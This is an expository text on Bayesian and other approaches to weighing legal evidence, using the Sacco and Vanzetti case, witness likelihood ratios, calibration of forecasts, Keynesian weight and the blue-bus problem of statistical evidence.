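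Kadane and Schum considered 395 items of evidence. Of these, 226 came from the trial, whose transcript runs to more than 2,200 pages, and 169 emerged afterwards. They judged 164 items to be directly relevant, and the other 231 were the ancillary items mentioned earlier. The prosecution had to prove that someone killed Berardelli, that the killing happened during a robbery of the payroll, and that Sacco intentionally shot him with Vanzetti's help. The defence disputed only the last point. To prove it, the prosecution relied on witnesses who identified the two men, on the firearms, and on the men's behaviour after their arrest, which supposedly revealed a guilty conscience.

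### Wigmore's charts

To organise this material, Kadane and Schum used a method that the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published in 1913. The analyst first writes a numbered "key list" of every item of evidence, every intermediate conclusion and every point to be proved. Wigmore also advised writing down the generalisations that justify each step. The analyst then draws a chart with lines running up from each item of evidence, through the intermediate conclusions, to the final point. In one of Wigmore's examples, the question at the top was whether a man called Moses Young had died of poison.

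A line straight from "Pelser says he saw Sacco" to "Sacco shot Berardelli" would skip several steps, and the chart is meant to expose such gaps before an opponent does. In this version of the chart, ancillary evidence points at a main line from the side, because it affects how strong that step is. The finished network had 28 sectors, one for each issue or line of argument. Kadane and Schum built it from the prosecutors' standpoint, and Schum stresses that another analyst might construct quite different arguments from the same evidence.

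Wigmore marked the strength of each step in words and had no method for combining the steps. Kadane and Schum supplied one by replacing the words with probabilities. They derived formulas for likelihood ratios for the simpler parts of the network and used a computer program for the more complicated parts.

Colleagues told Schum that his lines ran the wrong way, because h and f are probabilities of a report given an event, not of an event given a report. He answered that Wigmore's charts show how a person reasons from evidence to a conclusion. Bayes's rule connects the two directions, so the choice doesn't change the arithmetic.

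### What the witnesses at the scene reported

One sector of the network covers seven people who testified about the scene at or near the time of the shooting. Two of them testified for the prosecution and were regarded as its star witnesses. The shooting took place in front of the Rice and Hutchins factory, where Lewis Pelser worked on the second floor. He testified that he heard shots, looked out of a window and saw a man whom he identified at the trial as Sacco. Lewis Wade was in the street, about 150 feet away. He would only say that he saw a man who "looked like" Sacco.

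The defence used other witnesses to challenge Pelser's testimony. Constantino, who worked with him, said that Pelser and several others dived under a workbench when the shots began. *Arguments in the Sacco and Vanzetti case*, a summary based largely on Kadane and Schum's book, adds two more witnesses. McCullum said that Pelser could not have seen the shooting, and Brenner said that he was not near the window. Constantino and Brenner both became less sure under cross-examination, but Pelser admitted under his own cross-examination that he had been under the bench.

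Pelser admitted, against his own interest as a witness, that he had been under the bench. After that, the other three witnesses' evidence that he was there hardly mattered. It was still uncertain whether he had been there the whole time.

### Pelser's likelihood ratio

Let H be the hypothesis that Sacco shot Berardelli and E the event that Sacco was at the scene. Pelser reported E, so the formula for a single report applies. P(E|H) is 1, because the gunman had to be there. The other values here are invented for illustration and are not Kadane and Schum's. Let the probability that Sacco was at the scene if he did not shoot Berardelli be 0.05, and let Pelser's h be 0.6 and his f be 0.3. Then

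L for Pelser = 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.6 / 0.315 = 1.9

These rates would suit a juror who thinks there is one chance in three that Pelser really looked out of the window. If he did look, the juror gives him a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. If he didn't, he saw nothing and would have named Sacco 42.5 per cent of the time regardless of who was in the street. Weighting the two possibilities by their probabilities gives 0.6 and 0.3. The testimony about the workbench enters the calculation by changing h and f.

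### Wade's likelihood ratio, given Pelser

Wade reported a different event, R, that someone who looked like Sacco was at the scene. If Sacco was there, R is certain, since nobody suggested that the robbers wore disguises. If Sacco was not there, let the probability of R be 0.1. Let Wade's hit rate for R be 0.7 and his false-positive rate 0.1.

The value of Wade's report depends on how probable it already is that Sacco was at the scene, given what Pelser said. If Sacco is guilty, he was certainly there. If he is innocent, Bayes's rule gives

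P(E|Pelser's report, not-H) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.03 / 0.315 = 0.095

If Sacco is innocent, then, the probability that someone who looked like him was there is 0.095 × 1 + 0.905 × 0.1, or 0.186. Wade would report such a man with a probability of 0.186 × 0.7 + 0.814 × 0.1, or 0.211. If Sacco is guilty, R is certain and the probability of Wade's report is 0.7. Therefore

L for Wade, given Pelser = 0.7 / 0.211 = 3.3

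Together the two reports have a ratio of 1.9 × 3.3, or about 6.3. Without Pelser's report, Wade's ratio would have been 3.7. Multiplying 1.9 by 3.7 gives 7.1, which is too high because it counts part of the evidence for Sacco's presence twice. The order of the reports doesn't affect the total. If the jurors start with Wade at 3.7, Pelser's ratio is only 1.7, and the product is again about 6.3.

The more credible Pelser is, the less Wade adds.

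| Pelser's h and f | Ratio for Pelser | Ratio for Wade, given Pelser | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing (h = f) | 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 13 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 17 | 1.2 | 19 |
| 1 and 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

If Pelser is perfectly credible, Sacco was at the scene, and so a man who looked like Sacco was there. Wade would then be just as likely to report such a man whether or not Sacco fired, so his report has a likelihood ratio of 1. Schum calls this redundancy. Wade's report is redundant here even though, in these figures, he is a much better witness than Pelser. His report carries the most weight for jurors who disbelieve Pelser.

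No combination in the table has a force greater than 20, which is the force of Sacco's presence at the scene. To exceed that, the prosecution would have needed evidence about what he did there.

Wade's ratio also depends on the chance that another man looked like Sacco. If the probability of a lookalike is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the ratio given Pelser's testimony falls from 3.3 to 1.6. A probability of 0.01 raises the ratio only to 4.3. As with line-ups, a juror should therefore ask whether investigators chose Sacco because he resembled the gunman.

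The calculation still assumes that no common influence misled both Pelser and Wade. If there is a 5 per cent chance that such an influence, for example seeing Sacco in custody, would have led both to testify as they did regardless of the truth, their combined ratio falls from 6.3 to 4.0.

### The defence witnesses

Four defence witnesses (Liscomb, Iscorla, Cerro and Guiderris) had been just across the street and testified that Sacco was not the man who shot the guard. A fifth, Albert Frantello, had passed the two men at the fence five minutes before the shooting and said that Sacco was not one of them.

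Laplace's formula, which would set five witnesses against two and favor the majority, doesn't fit this case because the seven did not report the same event. Frantello's evidence helps Sacco only if the men he saw were the men who attacked the guards, as several witnesses said they were. Frantello also reported that one of the men spoke "American", while the jurors could hear that Sacco spoke broken English. That detail is valuable because it doesn't depend on Frantello's memory for faces. The prosecution tested his observation in court by questioning him about jurors he had been asked to view, and he got some of their characteristics wrong. Such a test is a rare chance to measure a particular witness's accuracy, but recalling jurors in a courtroom is a different task from noticing two men by a fence.

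The four witnesses across the street show how much the result can depend on whether reports are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each would deny that Sacco was the gunman 80 per cent of the time if he was not and 30 per cent of the time if he was. One denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.375 for guilt. Four independent denials have a combined ratio of about 0.02, which favours innocence by about 51 to 1. Multiplying this by the ratio of 6.3 for Pelser and Wade leaves the six reports favouring innocence by about 8 to 1.

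Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all four would deny it whoever fired, perhaps because the same obstruction hid one of the gunmen from that side of the street. This small chance of shared error removes most of the force of the defence's largest group of witnesses. Their combined evidence then favours innocence by only 7.6 to 1, and the six reports together are almost neutral, at 1.2 to 1.

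The way lawyers find witnesses creates another dependence. If 50 people had watched the shooting, and 30 per cent of them would deny that Sacco fired even if he did, the defence could expect to find about 15 who would deny it. Producing four of them would then prove very little. The same reasoning applies to the prosecution, so the number of witnesses on each side may reflect how hard the lawyers looked. The jurors would need to know how many bystanders each side had interviewed, and what the ones who weren't called to testify had said.

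### Evidence that is stronger together

The firearms evidence shows the opposite of redundancy. George Magrath, the surgeon who performed the autopsy, took four bullets from Berardelli's body, scratched a Roman numeral on the base of each and testified that bullet III had caused the death. The prosecution produced a .32-calibre bullet marked III and the .32-calibre Colt pistol that it said Sacco was carrying when police arrested him. It argued that marks on the bullet matched those on bullets test-fired from the Colt.

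A match between the fatal bullet and Sacco's pistol would not alone show that Sacco was the killer, because somebody else might have used the pistol. Evidence that Sacco fired it during the robbery would not be enough either, because his shots might have missed. But if he fired the pistol and the fatal bullet came from it, both alternative explanations are much harder to maintain. Schum calls such evidence synergistic. Multiplying the two separate ratios would understate its combined force, whereas multiplying the ratios for Pelser and Wade overstates theirs.

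Each of these steps rests on people's reports as well. Jurors had to accept that the bullet in court was the one Magrath had marked, that the Colt in court was the one the police had taken from Sacco, and that Sacco had fired it. Pelser, who testified that Sacco was present, was also a witness on the last point, because he said he saw Sacco fire a weapon. If he was under the workbench throughout, both pieces of his evidence fail. An analyst who entered them in separate sectors of the chart, as though they came from two people, would repeat the mistake illustrated by the shared-error calculation.

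### Disagreement between the assessors

Kadane and Schum ran their calculations under different sets of beliefs about the witnesses, and Schum describes the results as endings to different stories. They also compared their own likelihood ratios with those of a historian who knew the case well. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* cites the differences between the three sets as a compelling illustration that such ratios are personal.

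The historian, Kaiser, argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the evidence in *Postmortem*, the 1985 book he wrote with William Young, showed both men to be almost certainly innocent. An expert who has already reached a conclusion may find it hard to judge each item of evidence on its own. But Kaiser had presumably reached his conclusion by studying the same evidence, so his disagreement with two statisticians of evidence is not a sign that he was the one who was wrong.

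The formulas can at least show where people disagree. If one juror thinks Pelser saw nothing and another gives him rates of 0.8 and 0.1, their ratios for Pelser are 1 and 5.9, almost six times apart. For Pelser and Wade together the ratios are 3.7 and 13, about three and a half times apart, because Wade's testimony raises the ratio by a larger factor for the juror who dismisses Pelser. Instead of arguing about Sacco's guilt, the two jurors could discuss how long Pelser stayed under the bench, which affects how much he could have seen.

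Kadane later expressed doubts about attaching odds to a Wigmore chart in *A comparison of graphical methods* (Dawid, Dotto and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. According to the paper, a Wigmore chart does not by itself address how plausible a chain of argument is, odds may not be a natural tool to use with one, and whether and how to combine the two remains an open question. The paper uses the trial of Amanda Knox and Raffaele Sollecito for the murder of Meredith Kercher to compare Wigmore charts, Bayesian networks and chain event graphs. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probabilities depend on the events linked to it. The paper concludes that Wigmore charts suit lawyers, Bayesian networks suit forensic scientists and chain event graphs suit the police.

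Hepler, Dawid and Leucari (2007), in *Object-oriented graphical representations of complex patterns of evidence*, set out to merge the best features of Wigmore charts and Bayesian networks. Leclerc, Verges and Vial (2022) report that probabilistic networks increasingly challenged Wigmore's method, but that software has revived interest in it. They give the example of a proposed algorithm that would help people turn a list of evidence into a chart.

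Software can draw the chart and do the multiplication, but someone still has to choose the probabilities. *Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* notes that the experts who could model a whole case have no authority to do so, while the judges and jurors who have the authority usually lack the skill. The paper sets this problem aside to ask whether such a model is possible even in principle, but for a jury the problem of skill and authority may be the more serious obstacle. Twelve people would have to agree on probabilities for 164 directly relevant items, using 231 others as their grounds, and decide which of the witnesses could have been wrong for the same reason.

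## Checking judgments about events that cannot be repeated

Even if twelve jurors agree that the probability that the accused was in the street is 0.7, the frequentist's complaint still applies, because learning where he was could not refute a figure that allows for either outcome. Pearl (2013) points out in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* that once people observe an event, its probability becomes 1 or 0, which rules out every figure in between equally. A film of the South Braintree shooting would not have shown which of the assessors who disagreed about Sacco had judged the evidence best.

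The outcome of a one-off event cannot show that the probability someone gave it was wrong, unless that probability was 0 or 1, but a collection of such judgments is much easier to check. If someone gives a probability of 0.9 to each of five unconnected events and none of them happens, either the figures were bad or something with a chance of one in 100,000 has occurred. The events can be as different as a burglary and the signing of a letter. People's judgments about unique events form a series that anyone who learns the outcomes can check, despite von Mises's objection that a unique event itself belongs to no series.

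### Calibration and scoring

A person is well calibrated if 80 per cent of the events she calls 80 per cent probable happened, 30 per cent of those she calls 30 per cent probable happened, and so on. In an invented test, three analysts judge the same 20 statements about unrelated past events, such as that a certain ship was in port on a certain day. Records then show which statements are true. Ann gives ten of them a probability of 0.8 and the other ten 0.2. Eight of the first ten and two of the second ten are true. Ben gives all twenty a probability of 0.5. Cara sorts the statements into the same two groups as Ann but gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

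The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), so a lower score is better. Of the ten statements to which Ann gave a probability of 0.8, eight were true, and each contributes 0.2², or 0.04. The other two were false, and each contributes 0.8², or 0.64. The average is 0.16. Her probabilities of 0.2 give the same average.

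| Analyst | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Calibration error is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of statements that were true, which for Cara is (0.95 − 0.8)². Discrimination measures how well an analyst separated true statements from false ones. Half of all the statements were true, but the share was 80 per cent in one of Ann's groups and 20 per cent in the other, so her discrimination is (0.8 − 0.5)². The Brier score is the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the questions were, here 0.5 × 0.5. Good calibration is not enough, because Ben is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about any particular statement.

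The Brier score also gives people a reason to state what they believe. If an analyst believes that a statement has a probability p of being true but says q, the penalty she should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A rule that used the difference without squaring it would not be proper. Someone who believed 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for saying 1, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

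A short record is weak evidence that Ann's probabilities are accurate. If only 60 per cent of the statements she calls 80 per cent probable were true in the long run, a set of ten would still contain eight or more true statements about one time in six. A set of a hundred would almost never contain 80 or more.

### A test on intelligence forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied these measures to forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. From March 2005 to December 2011, the analysts assigned numerical probabilities to the forecasts in internal versions of their reports. In one forecast, they gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later checked what had happened. Mandel and Barnes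 removed forecasts with unclear outcomes and a few others, which left 1,514 to score.

The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every forecast the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. About 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 0.5. The stated probabilities typically differed from the observed frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mainly because the analysts were too cautious. Moving each figure to a more extreme point on their scale, for example from 0.75 to 0.9, would have cut the gap to less than 5 points. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy this correction without first studying their own forecasts.

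These results are impressive for events that nobody could repeat, but they do not measure individual analysts very cleanly, because managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented on it. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out about 20 per cent of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was unclear, but giving those cases intermediate outcomes raised the score only to 0.090. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them. The analysts had expressed these forecasts in words such as "likely", which the researchers translated into numbers. Calibration was again very good, with some underconfidence, and the researchers found no evidence that the topics had simply been easy.

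Mandel and Barnes compare the Canadian forecasts with those in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts were overconfident. The forecasts of Tetlock's best group accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the Canadian forecasts. A good record therefore supports a new judgment only if similar people made that judgment, about a similar question and with similar checking. Deciding which records are similar enough is again the reference class problem, applied to the person who judges the evidence.

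### Why past crimes are harder

A forecast about the next six months can usually be checked after six months, but the truth about a past crime may never be known. About a quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the Canadian reports were explanations, for example of what had probably caused a past event, and Mandel and Barnes did not score them. A jury's verdict can't be used to check a judgment about a crime either, because the jury bases its verdict on the same evidence.

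The cases in which the truth comes out are not typical. DNA could clear Ronald Cotton because the crime left biological traces that somebody kept, but a shot fired across a street may leave none. Suppose, with invented figures, that jurors put the probability of guilt at 0.9 in each of 100 cases, and 90 of the defendants are guilty, so the jurors are perfectly calibrated. Proof later emerges for three of the ten innocent defendants, who have a strong reason to look for it, but for only nine of the 90 guilty ones. Anyone who scored the jurors on these 12 cases would find that a quarter of the defendants were innocent and conclude that the jurors were badly overconfident. If the proof came mostly from guilty people who later confessed, the same jurors would seem to have been right more often than they were.

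Testers can avoid this bias by choosing questions to which they already know the answers, as researchers do when they stage crimes. A judge or analyst who does well on such questions deserves more trust than one who has never been tested. But such a test can't reproduce a year-long investigation or a contested trial, so it supports only a cautious estimate of how well the same person would judge a murder case.

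### Judging the same evidence in different ways

Schum and Martin concluded that no "true" weight exists for a body of trial evidence about a unique event, so they tested whether people's judgments were consistent instead. If someone judges the same evidence by several methods that should agree, and the answers differ, at least one answer is wrong.

The participants were ten men and ten women, all Rice University students who had never taken a college course in probability. Over five and a half weeks, each read 12 invented criminal cases containing four to six main items of testimony, and judged every case in three ways. One way was to give a single likelihood ratio for the whole case. Another was to give a ratio for each testimony, which the researchers then multiplied together. The most detailed way was to estimate the probability of each step, such as how likely a witness was to report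 the defendant's presence if he was there and guilty. The researchers then calculated the ratios from formulas like those used earlier for the shopkeeper. This method took 332 estimates from each participant.

| What participants judged | Median ratio when the result favoured guilt | Agreement on how to rank the cases (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole case | 2 | 0.17 |
| Each testimony | 5 | 0.54 |
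| Each step | 10 | 0.29 |

All three methods agreed on whether a case favoured guilt or innocence in only 117 of 240 comparisons. The whole-case judgment and the one built from separate testimonies agreed in 55 per cent, and the two more detailed methods agreed in 76 per cent. The detailed methods also gave higher ratios. Schum and Martin suggest that people who judge a whole case at once may lose or discard some of the evidence, or may dislike large numbers. The higher ratios are not necessarily better, since nobody knows the right ones.

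The clearest errors appeared when participants judged each testimony as a whole. Four times in the 12 cases, two witnesses who seemed about equally credible reported the same event. Participants gave both witnesses almost exactly the same weight, although the second report should add less once the first has made the event probable. Schum and Martin measured this with a slope that equals 1 when both witnesses get the same weight. The slope ranged from 0.84 to 1.16 for whole testimonies, but from 0.17 to 0.66 when Schum and Martin calculated the weights from the participants' own estimates of the steps. Participants made the same mistake when the reports were different but closely related, such as when one witness sees a man at the scene and another finds his coat there.

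The shopkeeper's case shows how large an error this mistake can cause. With h at 0.8 and f at 0.1, her report that the accused was in the street had a likelihood ratio of 5.9 for guilt and raised the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.40. A second, conditionally independent witness with the same rates should multiply the new odds by only 2.6, which raises the probability to 0.63. A juror who multiplies by 5.9 again instead gets 0.80.

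Participants also mishandled contradictory testimony. Six pairs of witnesses contradicted each other, which gave 120 judgments of the second witness. In 57 of these, the participant either gave the second testimony no weight or counted it as support for the first. When the same participants estimated the separate steps in those cases, their estimates implied that the second testimony counted against the first, as it should.

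Schum and Martin argue that the formulas alone do not explain the improvement, because the results depended on the participants' estimates, which could have reproduced the errors. The questions probably helped, because someone asked how likely an event already is, given what the first witness said, can hardly overlook that witness. However, in six pairs where the researchers meant the first testimony to make the second more valuable, participants gave both about the same weight, whether or not they used the step-by-step method. The experiment also differed greatly from a jury trial, since its participants were twenty students reading transcripts alone. It gives a good reason to check an overall impression against its parts, although consistency between them does not guarantee that the judgment is correct.

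### Completeness

A consistent judgment may also rest on very little evidence, in which case Keynes would say it has little weight. *A Treatise on Probability* compares an urn that holds black and white balls in equal numbers with one that holds them in unknown proportions, where each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the argument about the first has more weight. Keynes wrote that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability the difference between them.

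Keynes did not think that an argument of greater weight was more likely to be right. One half is the correct probability for each urn given the information available. He also thought that people often could not compare the weights of two bodies of evidence unless one contained everything in the other and more. He wasn't sure that the idea of weight had much practical importance, and he saw no clear principle for deciding how much evidence to collect before acting. The rule suggested earlier for the street lamp, to stop asking when no further answer could change the decision, is at least a partial principle.

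Two versions of the street case differ in the same way as the two urns. In one trial, the police have only taken a shopkeeper's statement. The jurors think there is a two in three chance that the street lamp was working. If it was, her h is 0.95 and her f is 0.05. If it was out, she was guessing, and both rates are 0.5. Her average h is therefore 0.8 and her average f is 0.2. In the other trial, a different shopkeeper says she saw a man from much further away. The police have established that she has no grudge against him, that nobody paid her, that her story has not changed, that the lamp was working and that nothing blocked her view. They have also tested her at her window at night. She reported the man in 80 of the 100 tests when he was in the street and in 20 of the 100 when he was not. The prior odds are 1 to 4 in both trials.

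| | Statement only | Full investigation |
|---|---|---|
| h and f | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Probability that the man was there | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Checks passed, out of five | None made | Five |
| Probability after one more inquiry | 0.83 if the lamp was working, 0.20 if it was out | 0.52 to 0.48 after ten more tests without him, if she makes from none to four false reports |

### Cohen's Baconian scale

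The checks in the third row are the kind that Cohen used to test generalisations about a witness, and his "Baconian" probability grades a conclusion by the checks it has passed. The investigator makes the checks in order of importance, and a conclusion that has passed the first three of five has a grade of 3/5. These grades cannot be added or multiplied like ordinary fractions. If two conclusions each have a grade of 3/5, the claim that both are true also has a grade of 3/5, whereas two independent events with probabilities of 0.6 have a joint probability of 0.36.

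Cohen also objected that ordinary probability seems to produce evidence out of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rumour that the defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar. The rumour is weak evidence, so the probability that he was in the bar is low and the probability that he was not must be high, as if the rumour were strong evidence that he was somewhere else. Cohen's scale allows both claims to have no support.

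The usual reply is that the likelihood ratio, not the final probability, measures the strength of evidence. If the prior probability that he was in the bar was 0.1 and the rumour has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the probability rises to 0.11. The 0.89 probability that he wasn't there comes entirely from the prior. This answers the logical point, but someone who hears only "0.89" still can't tell how little anyone has investigated.

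Cohen's scale does show that, but it also gives the second shopkeeper's testimony the highest grade even though there is an even chance that the man she named was somewhere else. It therefore can't replace the probability. The grade also depends on who draws up the list of tests. Schum and Martin note that Cohen considered his system better suited to legal matters than ordinary probability, but they kept to ordinary probability because they thought only it could capture all the subtleties of evidence.

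### How far the probability would move

Many Bayesians reply that they need no second scale. Pearl, developing an idea of de Finetti's, argues that people are unsure of a probability when they know of fairly likely possibilities that would change it substantially. Most people are confident that an ordinary coin has a probability of one half of landing heads. They are less confident about a coin made in a crooked gambler's basement, though they also say one half if they have no idea which way he might have weighted it. Pearl supposes a 10 per cent chance that the second coin is weighted to land heads 60 per cent of the time and a 10 per cent chance that it is weighted to land heads 40 per cent of the time.

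The last row of the table shows the same difference between the shopkeepers. After the first one's report, there is about a 48 per cent chance that the lamp was working and a 52 per cent chance that it was out. The jurors know that the inquiry would change their probability a lot, to either 0.83 or 0.20, but they can't know in advance which way it would move, because the average of the two figures, weighted by these chances, is 0.5.

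Pearl counts only possible discoveries about the direct causes of the event and of the evidence already in hand. He excludes effects of the event itself, and illustrates why with a hidden bell that will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would settle how the coin landed, but being told that it exists makes nobody less confident that the probability of heads is one half. In the shopkeeper's case, the lamp counts because it affected what he or she reported, while a photograph of the street that may exist somewhere is excluded because, like the bell's ring, it would be an effect of the event.

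A probability doesn't become more secure just because no new evidence is available to change it. Pearl takes an example from Spiegelhalter in which a patient has a 10 per cent chance of stomach cancer, judging only by how common it is among patients at the clinic. After asking the patient many questions, the specialist may still put the chance at 10 per cent but be more willing to act on it. If the patient refuses to answer any questions, the specialist has no answers that could change the figure, but it is no more secure than before. Similarly, a fire that destroyed the council's records of the lamp would make the first shopkeeper's 0.5 harder to change without making it better founded.

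This account captures most of what people mean by completeness, but it has two limits. It depends on the model, because in a model with enough physics, tiny differences in the throw would move every coin's probability to nearly 0 or 1. It also doesn't always match Keynes's weight. If the jurors had been almost sure that the lamp was working and then heard that it had been flickering all week, they would have more evidence but a less stable probability. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*, says that weight has no generally accepted formal measure and defends one based on how imprecise a probability is. Naming the open questions is probably more useful to a jury than reducing them to a number.

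Missing evidence sometimes changes the probability itself. Suppose the police would have told the court about the first shopkeeper's lamp 90 per cent of the time if it was working, but only 30 per cent if it was out. Their silence makes it much more likely that the lamp was out, and the probability that the man was there falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal to lower the probability of guilt when the evidence is one-sided or incomplete. Lowering it is reasonable when somebody could have produced the missing evidence and did not, but if the evidence never existed, its absence is no reason to change the probability.

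Dale Nance discusses Keynesian weight at length in *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) and rejects the assumption that it must be just one part of an overall judgment of how well the evidence justifies a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nance holds that the evidence at a trial should include everything one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. This standard is more practical than requiring that no possible evidence could change the probability, since such evidence could nearly always turn up.

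### Checks for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a probability for a past event can check the following:

- Ask whether the person who made the judgment has a record of similar ones with known outcomes, and how those cases came to be resolved.
- Work out the probability from its separate steps and compare it with the person's overall impression. If the two differ, look for evidence that the person has ignored or counted twice.
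- For each pair of witnesses, ask what the second would add if the first were certainly right, and make sure that contradictory reports move the odds in opposite directions.
- Replace the doubtful inputs with the plausible values most favourable to the accused. In an American paternity case, *State v. Boyd*, a genetic match that one unrelated man in 1,121 would share gave a probability of paternity above 0.9 for any prior above about 0.008, so the exact prior hardly mattered.
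- List the evidence that a careful investigation would have produced, and find out why any of it is missing.
- Calculate how far the probability would move if each open question were answered, and report that range with the figure.

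## Whether a reliable witness proves more than a bare statistic

Even a probability that passes all these checks may not justify a verdict. Suppose a bus hits a pedestrian and drives away, on a road where only two companies, Blue and Grey, run buses. In one trial, the companies run equal numbers of buses, and a witness with an h of 0.8 and an f of 0.2 says that the bus was blue. In another trial, nobody saw the colour, but Blue runs 80 per cent of the buses. The probability that a blue bus hit the pedestrian is 0.8 in both trials, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more probable than not. Yet most people would hold Blue liable only in the trial with the witness.

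Courts have not been entirely consistent in similar cases. Thomson (1986) discusses *Smith v Rapid Transit* (1945), in which a woman sued a bus company over harm caused by a negligently driven bus on Main Street. She could show only that the company had the sole franchise for a bus line on that street, and the Massachusetts court rejected her claim. But in *Kaminsky v Hertz*, a Michigan court accepted that a claim about a yellow truck with a Hertz logo could rest on the fact that Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.

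People may prefer a claim backed by a witness to a more probable claim backed only by a statistic. Gardiner, in *The Burden of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, compares two claims against a taxi company. In one, the company runs 75 per cent of the town's taxis. In the other, it runs half of them, and a witness who is right about colours 70 per cent of the time says the taxi was the company's. Gardiner reports that courts are much more likely to accept the claim with the witness.

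### Wells's experiments

The psychologist Gary Wells tested this preference on mock jurors in 1992. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) describes the case they read, in which a colour-blind woman, Mrs Prob, sues the Blue Bus Company because a bus swerved on a county road and killed her dog. Only the Blue and Grey companies use the road. Some participants read that 80 per cent of its traffic came from the Blue company.

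Others read about a weigh-station attendant who logged a blue bus at 11.30, ten minutes' drive from where a bus hit the dog at 11.40. Records showed that he wrote "grey" for 20 per cent of blue buses and "blue" for 20 per cent of grey ones. In another version, which Tripp reused, an investigator compared tyre tracks from the dog with all ten buses of each company. The tracks matched 80 per cent of the blue buses and 20 per cent of the grey ones.

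| Evidence | Prior odds on blue | Probability of the evidence if blue | Probability if grey | Probability of blue | Did most mock jurors find liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the traffic is blue | 4 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | No |
| Attendant logged a blue bus | 1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | Far more often |
| Tyre tracks | 1 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |

Participants gave about the same probability whichever evidence they read, so they had not misunderstood the numbers. They did not treat a probability well above 0.5 as enough for a verdict. Wells suggested that evidence affects a verdict only if rejecting the claim would also mean rejecting the evidence. A juror who decides that a grey bus killed the dog must conclude that the attendant's entry was wrong, but can still accept everything the traffic official said.

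Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) later repeated the study in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* and, by Tripp's account, found evidence against this explanation. They also found that participants accepted a computer program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's, so the preference isn't simply for people over numbers. Their most successful idea was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant's innocence, but measures of what participants imagined explained only part of the effect. Sykes and Johnson found that surprise at learning that the less likely company was responsible helped explain verdicts in one version of the case but not in another.

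### A causal connection with the accident

Thomson's explanation is that the witness's report has the right kind of causal connection with the accident. If the report is true, the blue bus caused her to make it. The accident did not cause the Blue company's share of the traffic. Gardiner lists the three connections that Thomson allows. A crime can cause evidence, as when a thief leaves fingerprints. Evidence can point to a cause of the crime, such as a gambling debt that drove someone to steal. Or the crime and the evidence can have a common cause. The attendant's log fits the third, because he didn't see the accident, but the same blue bus could have led to both his entry and the dog's death.

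Thomson held that evidence causally connected to the fact in dispute can "guarantee" a conclusion in a way that a statistic cannot. In lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the complaint is that a court relying only on a company's market share would be right only by luck. But the jurors in the trial with the witness know only that she said the bus was blue. If the bus was grey, no blue bus caused her report, so the jurors can't be sure the causal connection exists unless they are already sure the bus was blue.

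Thomson partly anticipated this, arguing that jurors in a civil case need only think it more probable than not that a guarantee exists. This separates the two trials, since the company's market share offers no guarantee, however large it is. But it also means that the guarantee need only probably exist, and if the risk of error is one in five in both trials, Thomson still has to explain why the causal connection should decide the case.

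Some statistics have causal connections too. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* gives counterexamples, and Gardiner describes one in which organisers sold ten seats for a concert and 80 people attended. Oppy, one of the 80, sneaked in only because he saw so many others doing it. The high rate of gatecrashing helped to cause his offence, but it still seems a poor basis for convicting him. A defender could reply that the cause was Oppy's noticing the crowd, which is a fact about him and not a bare statistic. The tyre tracks in Wells's experiment are harder to dismiss. The bus that killed the dog left them, yet most participants treated them like the traffic figure.

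### Whether the evidence would have been different

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, start from a similar pair of cases, with a witness who is about 70 per cent reliable. They argue that the witness's evidence is sensitive to the truth, because she probably would not have said the bus was blue if it had not been. The Blue company's share of the traffic, by contrast, would have been the same whichever bus had caused the accident.

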